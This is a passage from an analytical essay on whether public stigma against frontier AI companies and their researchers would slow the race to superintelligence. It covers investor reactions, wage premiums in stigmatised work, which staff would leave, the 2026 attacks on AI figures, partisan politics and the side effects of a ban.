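Distrust of AI companies is the closest the public has come to stigmatising anyone. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that these companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. That distrust could hurt the companies, but most of the people who feel it have nothing the companies need, and many are customers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened.

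The companies do need investors' money. Anthropic registered its share offering in October, a month after Coxon resigned, and the $2 trillion valuation it sought suggests that its managers and bankers didn't expect stigma to deter buyers. A lower sale price wouldn't be enough to show that it had, because investors may instead be responding to slowing growth, which fell from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). A clearer sign of stigma would be large pension funds refusing to buy the shares at any price, as some already refuse to buy tobacco shares.

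## Could stigma fail or make matters worse?

If large pension funds refused to buy Anthropic's shares, other investors would probably buy them at a discount. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) cites a finding that "sin stocks", the shares of companies in businesses widely thought immoral, give higher returns than other shares, though the risk of lawsuits may explain part of the difference. When investors want a higher return, it costs a company more to raise money. If investors expected a company to earn $200 billion a year indefinitely and wanted a return of 10 per cent, they would value it at $2 trillion. If stigma made them want 12.5 per cent, they would value it at $1.6 trillion, and to raise $100 billion the company would have to sell 6.25 per cent of itself instead of 5 per cent. The founders would dislike giving up the larger share, but it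 wouldn't stop them from training a model.

Stigma could fail by hurting the companies too little. It could also make the race more dangerous, for example by driving out the most careful staff. Some of the possible harms would come from shaming people, while others would follow any serious campaign for a ban.

### Pay and pride

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public disapproved of their profession. If public opinion changed, he wrote, more people would take up the work and their pay would fall.

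Schneider and colleagues looked for the same effect in Switzerland. They asked students and a broadly representative sample of adults to rate the immorality of various industries, then compared the ratings with the hourly wages of tens of thousands of employees. After allowing for age, experience, managerial duties and several other things, they found that wages were between 7 and 15 per cent higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. (A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average.)

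That premium is tiny beside what an AI company stands to gain. In the earlier example, a firm had 2,000 researchers earning $1 million a year each, and it would stop on its own only if stigma cost it more than $30 billion. Raising their pay by 15 per cent would cost $1.5 billion over five years, a twentieth of that amount. The Swiss figures come from ordinary jobs in industries such as tobacco and weapons, so a much stronger stigma might cost more. But a company can hire the people who mind the stigma least, and has to pay only enough to attract them.

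Disgrace doesn't necessarily make people ashamed, either. In *How can you do it?*, Ashforth and Kreiner (1999) asked why people who do "dirty work" often think well of themselves. The term covers occupations that carry a physical, social or moral taint, and *Contextualizing Dirty Work* gives exterminators and prison officers as examples. Ashforth and Kreiner argued that the stigma itself helps create a strong culture among the workers. The workers reframe the job as something valuable, adjust their standards for judging it, and concentrate on its better parts. They also choose whom to compare themselves with and give less weight to what outsiders think.

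Frontier AI researchers already have what they need for all of this. They can say that a careful company has to get there first, that rivals spend less on safety, and that AI may cure cancer. Some of these claims may be true as well as comforting. But a researcher who believes them can treat each new insult as proof that outsiders don't understand. Managers can help as well. For *Normalizing dirty work*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers from 18 tainted occupations, who described giving their staff justifications, building social buffers around them and confronting critics.

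In Silicon Valley, the stigma currently falls on people who expect AI to end in disaster. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who conducts long off-the-record interviews with AI researchers, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer", the term for such people, had become the lowest-status label there. Building something disruptive was more admired, and one start-up advertised itself with the slogan "Cheat on everything". Sun thinks this steers impressionable young people away from careful work.

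Her observation also gives advocates of stigma their best reply. If a label can put young people off working on safety, then status matters to them, and another label might put them off joining a frontier company. Stigma is therefore more likely to work on students choosing a career than on staff who already have friends at the company, shares in it and a justification for working there. Stigma would also take years to slow the companies down.

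### Surviving a bad name

Hudson (2008) argues in *Against all odds* that organisations often persist even when stigma attaches to what they exist to do. Hudson calls this "core stigma", as distinct from "event stigma", which follows something like an accident. An organisation can recover from event stigma but not from core stigma.

Campaigners want the pursuit of superintelligence to carry a core stigma, but the companies are preparing for a backlash against a single event. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, October 2026), a reprint of an Axios report, described executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately rehearsing for a public revolt after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. Their main effort was to quickly educate members of Congress, to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises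 did not treat any scenario as inevitable. If the companies succeed, a disaster could lead to new safety rules without stopping the race.

An organisation with a core stigma usually survives by being discreet. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, studied men's bathhouses, which avoided negative attention and shielded their customers, suppliers and regulators from the stigma. A frontier AI company could hardly do the same, because it needs enormous data centres and sells to the general public.

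One reader of Geoffrey Miller's essay on moral backlash cited pornography as proof that a stigmatised industry can boom. Miller replied that a pornographic film needs only a couple of performers and a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas AI needs much more money, scarce staff and rented computing, all of which people could refuse to supply. Another reader mentioned cybercrime, which flourishes in countries whose governments tolerate it.

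Miller is right that the two industries differ. Anthropic can't quietly buy $110 billion of computing. But its suppliers, Amazon and SpaceX, also build AI models and are unlikely to drop a customer for doing the same. Stigma would therefore have to reach the chip makers, banks and insurers behind them, and it would weaken as it spread.

Stigma can even help its target. *Eliciting Acceptance for 'Illicit' Organizations* studied companies that stage mixed martial arts, a combat sport that critics condemned as ugly, lawless and harmful. It concluded that stigma can help an organisation win wider acceptance. The slogan "Cheat on everything" suggests that some technology companies also see a use for stigma. It probably wouldn't help companies pursuing superintelligence, because a cage fight endangers two people who agreed to take part, while superintelligence could endanger people who never agreed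 to the risk.

Companies could most easily escape the stigma by renaming their goal. Meta could rename its Superintelligence Labs and would lose only a boast that helps it recruit. Trump's order to call all AI "super intelligence" would make the change even easier, since the term no longer refers to anything specific. Campaigners could respond by condemning recursive self-improvement instead. They might also be tempted to condemn individual executives, who couldn't avoid blame by changing a label.

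### People who admire the goal

Some people want superintelligence for its own sake. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay written a few days after the Statement on Superintelligence, defends the view that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". The writer considers it mandatory to oppose any ban, but admits that people who hold this view are not powerful.

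An attendee at a conference told Sun that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after artificial general intelligence, but that he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be running the show. Another influential figure said he cared more about what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Sun does not think most people in the laboratories hold such views.

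Shame has little effect on such people, because they don't accept the standard they are accused of breaking. They are also too few to matter much on their own. If 10,000 people had the skills for frontier research and one in 20 held this view, there would be 500 of them, equal to a quarter of the staff of one firm in the example, and they would still need investors and suppliers. Few voters would want to be governed by somebody who calls them monkeys, so publicity for these opinions would probably help to pass a law, which would bind the researchers whatever they believed.

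### Who leaves and who stays

Stigma works best on people with a conscience, so it might drive out the researchers the public would most like to keep in the laboratories. One critic told Miller that shaming researchers might slow the field by 1 per cent while reducing its awareness of the danger by 10 per cent, though those numbers were a guess.

Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, of whom 400 are seriously worried about a catastrophe. A campaign persuades half of the worried researchers and 2 per cent of the others to leave, so 232 people go. The company may or may not manage to replace them, and 5 per cent of any recruits are worried.

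| | Before | After, without replacements | After, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2,000 | 1,768 | 2,000 |
| Worried researchers | 400 | 200 | 212 |
| Worried share | 20% | 11% | 11% |

At best, the company loses 12 per cent of its staff and perhaps slows down a little. If it can hire replacements, it doesn't slow down at all. In both cases, the share of its staff who are worried falls by almost half.

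Schneider and colleagues saw this kind of sorting in the laboratory. They first measured how willing each volunteer was to lie for money at a charity's expense, using a dice game in which reporting a higher number earned more. The volunteers then competed for jobs advising strangers. In the harmful job, they had to recommend the one option out of ten that cost the stranger money and reduced a donation for malaria treatment, and claim it was the best. Everyone could see photographs of who had taken which job. The harmful job paid more than an honest version of it, and volunteers who were more willing to lie did more of the harmful work.

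In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of harmful jobs, so refusing one could not prevent harm. Anyone who took a harmful job could pay to reduce the damage. A volunteer who cared only about results should have wanted a harmful job as much as a beneficial one, but the more scrupulous volunteers still avoided the harmful jobs. Stigma could therefore keep scrupulous people out of AI companies even if they would do more good inside.

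Surprisingly, people in the harmful jobs paid to reduce the damage more often than people in beneficial jobs paid to do extra good. Schneider and colleagues are not sure why, though they found some sign that the higher wages made it easier to be generous. People who stay in disreputable work may care more about harm than their choice of job suggests. This is only mildly reassuring, because a study volunteer who gives up a few francs is under far less pressure than a manager whose rival is about to release a better model.

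Some campaigners think safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting or controlling a model also make it a better product, that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones, and that safety methods can't keep up with the complexity other engineers add. If this is right, a stigma that emptied the safety teams would be an improvement. But OpenAI held back a model in September because it had done badly in safety tests, which required people to run those tests and be believed.

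Careful staff can also confirm a colleague's warning. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton backed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier companies since 2023, and listed insiders' support among the things that made Coxon's different. His warning carried weight because he had given something up and because people who still worked there confirmed it. A campaign that called everyone at the company a villain would have encouraged him to resign but might well have silenced the colleagues who backed him.

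Companies might also become quieter. The November statement that called Anthropic unsafe relied on Anthropic's own announcements, and a company that publishes less is harder to criticise. If the most candid company attracts the most shame, the others will learn to say little, as the bathhouses did. That matters because outsiders depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose. A legal duty to report dangerous results would largely solve this, because withholding them would be an offence.

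These harms come from shaming people and companies, and campaigners could reduce them by being careful about whom they shame. A participant in the online debates pointed out that saying "there is a lot of risk" is very different from saying "please stop everyone, including me". Companies say the first but not the second, and elected officials have noticed. Campaigners could ask researchers to make the second statement publicly, and respect those who do, whether or not they resign. That would give worried researchers an honourable way to stay, but it would mean giving up Miller's call to stigmatise everyone associated with building superintelligence.

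### From shame to violence

On 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a new data centre. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Four days later, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. Prosecutors say that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down with people inside. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he was carrying a list of names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis. Neither attack injured anyone.

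People soon blamed the campaigners. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* quoted the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thought that talk of extinction had radicalised the suspect more than worries about jobs or the environment had. Dean Ball called the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" out of control and said its potential to cause violence was no longer hypothetical.

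Moreno-Gama's writings support part of this charge. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that he predicted human extinction in an online essay and blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for deciding to risk it. The fear of extinction could have come from almost anyone who warns about superintelligence, including Hinton or Altman. The blame on a few men is closer to what a campaign to shame individuals would add. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in a counterterrorism journal, lists having a named person to blame among the key conditions that turn discontent into violence.

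Chief executives are the fairest targets for disapproval, but that disapproval also puts them in danger. *Beyond Misuse* adds that as executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to researchers on open campuses. A stigma that spread to ordinary engineers would therefore endanger people who have no guards.

Critics of the industry reply that it provokes some of the violence itself. According to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed both April attacks as terrorism in a study described by the Brazilian magazine Exame (*O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?*, 2026), but found no link between the two and no coordinated campaign. The think tank considers the belief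 that votes and protests cannot stop the technology an important warning sign, and gives the example of the African National Congress, whose members turned to sabotage in 1961 after police attacked protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation.

The campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI, which wants a pause in advanced AI development, said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its open chat server in about two years and been warned for one of them. Stop AI, a separate group, said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he learned that it would. Stop AI also said it had removed co-founders the year before for provocative remarks about violence. Miller had argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* that violence is almost always counterproductive, because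 activists lose their moral advantage.

Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies political movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderate wing more credible. But the attack gave the industry a reason to dismiss its critics. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible". His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, though he softened his objection after reading the full interview. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) warns governments against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat. *Beyond Misuse* argues that treating them that way would probably make violence more likely.

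PauseAI argues that peaceful groups reduce the danger of violence, because frightened people without one may act alone. If so, Tegmark's route is safer than Miller's. A campaign for a law gives people a petition to sign and candidates to support. Miller's plan asks people to shun AI developers without waiting for a law, and it offers them nothing else to do if shunning doesn't work. The evidence that peaceful groups reduce violence is thin and mostly historical comparison. By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

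### Risks that come with any ban

The Mindplex essay predicts that a Western ban would move research to China, to states such as North Korea and Iran, and to criminals. Criminals are the least plausible of these. They can misuse existing models, but they would struggle to build a better one, because training a very large model would take them years even with 1,000 hidden AI chips.

Governments are a more serious worry. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that, according to a court filing, the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven, but the attempt to recruit him suggests that other countries would welcome frontier staff. Engineers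 who had become unwelcome at home would have more reason to accept such offers. A military laboratory could also offer them secrecy and the gratitude of their country, which are good protection against stigma. So stigma could drive individuals abroad even without a ban, and a national ban could drive out whole companies. Chip controls applied by many countries would make both kinds of move less useful.

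**Warnings about AI's dangers can also advertise its power.** Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argues in The Batch's *The psychology of AI doom* that companies and some scientists have direct incentives to create fear of AI. Saying that a product might end the world can make it sound worth buying, and Anthropic warned investors of existential risk while seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. But companies that sell shares have to disclose risks or face lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus isn't always promotion. Coxon gave up money to deliver his warning, so it doesn't look like promotion either. Sun says that editors often ask her whether claims about AI's abilities are just marketing. She checks whether academics, independent experts and both political parties agree with the companies, as many of them do about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

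Any campaign for a ban has to talk about danger, so it can't completely avoid the risk of attracting investors. Stigma might do better than fear alone, because a reputation for danger may attract investors more easily than a reputation for endangering children. Campaigners can also help by choosing speakers who own no shares in the companies.

**The issue becomes partisan.** A discussion of *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, an analysis of earlier protest movements, suggested that a sustained backlash could slow or stop artificial general intelligence as long as both parties shared it. By October 2026, Axios listed a ban on superintelligence among the most heavy-handed Democratic proposals, while a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI had support from both parties. A partisan split threatens any campaign for a ban while Trump can veto one, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds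 of both houses of Congress.

Shaming makes the problem worse if it follows party lines. One reader warned Miller that if he told conservatives that AI was a liberal project, liberals might start defending it. The discussion of protest movements offered a more promising model in Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence, which stigmatised particular methods that people had previously accepted, such as chokeholds. Campaigners against superintelligence might likewise stigmatise letting AI improve itself without outside oversight, which Joel Thayer, whose think tank is close to Trump, has already criticised.

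**Disapproval spreads to useful AI.** A participant in the debates with Miller cited nuclear power as proof that a society can turn against a technology, but the example is worrying. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while it was still burning coal, and nine states still have nuclear weapons. High costs and accidents also counted against nuclear power, but protest was much more successful against reactors than against bombs because ordinary voters had more influence over reactors.

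The same thing may be happening with AI. Duffy reported vandalism against self-driving taxis and delivery robots, and by early September 2026 people had destroyed more than 240 cameras that use AI to read number plates. None of this slows the training of AI models. A reader of *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* doubted that public outrage would lead to well-aimed, worldwide measures. Sun has some sympathy with people who protest against data centres or boo speakers at graduations, because they feel they have no other way to influence what happens. Campaigning for a specific law would give them a better way, though a badly drafted law would also restrict useful tools.

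Stigma could also harm safety research. Sun thinks technical safety work has so far escaped much of the scorn that Silicon Valley directs at doomers, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have said the danger is real. The wider public has less reason to exempt safety researchers, and someone who despises Anthropic would see a person who tests its models for dangerous behaviour as just another employee.
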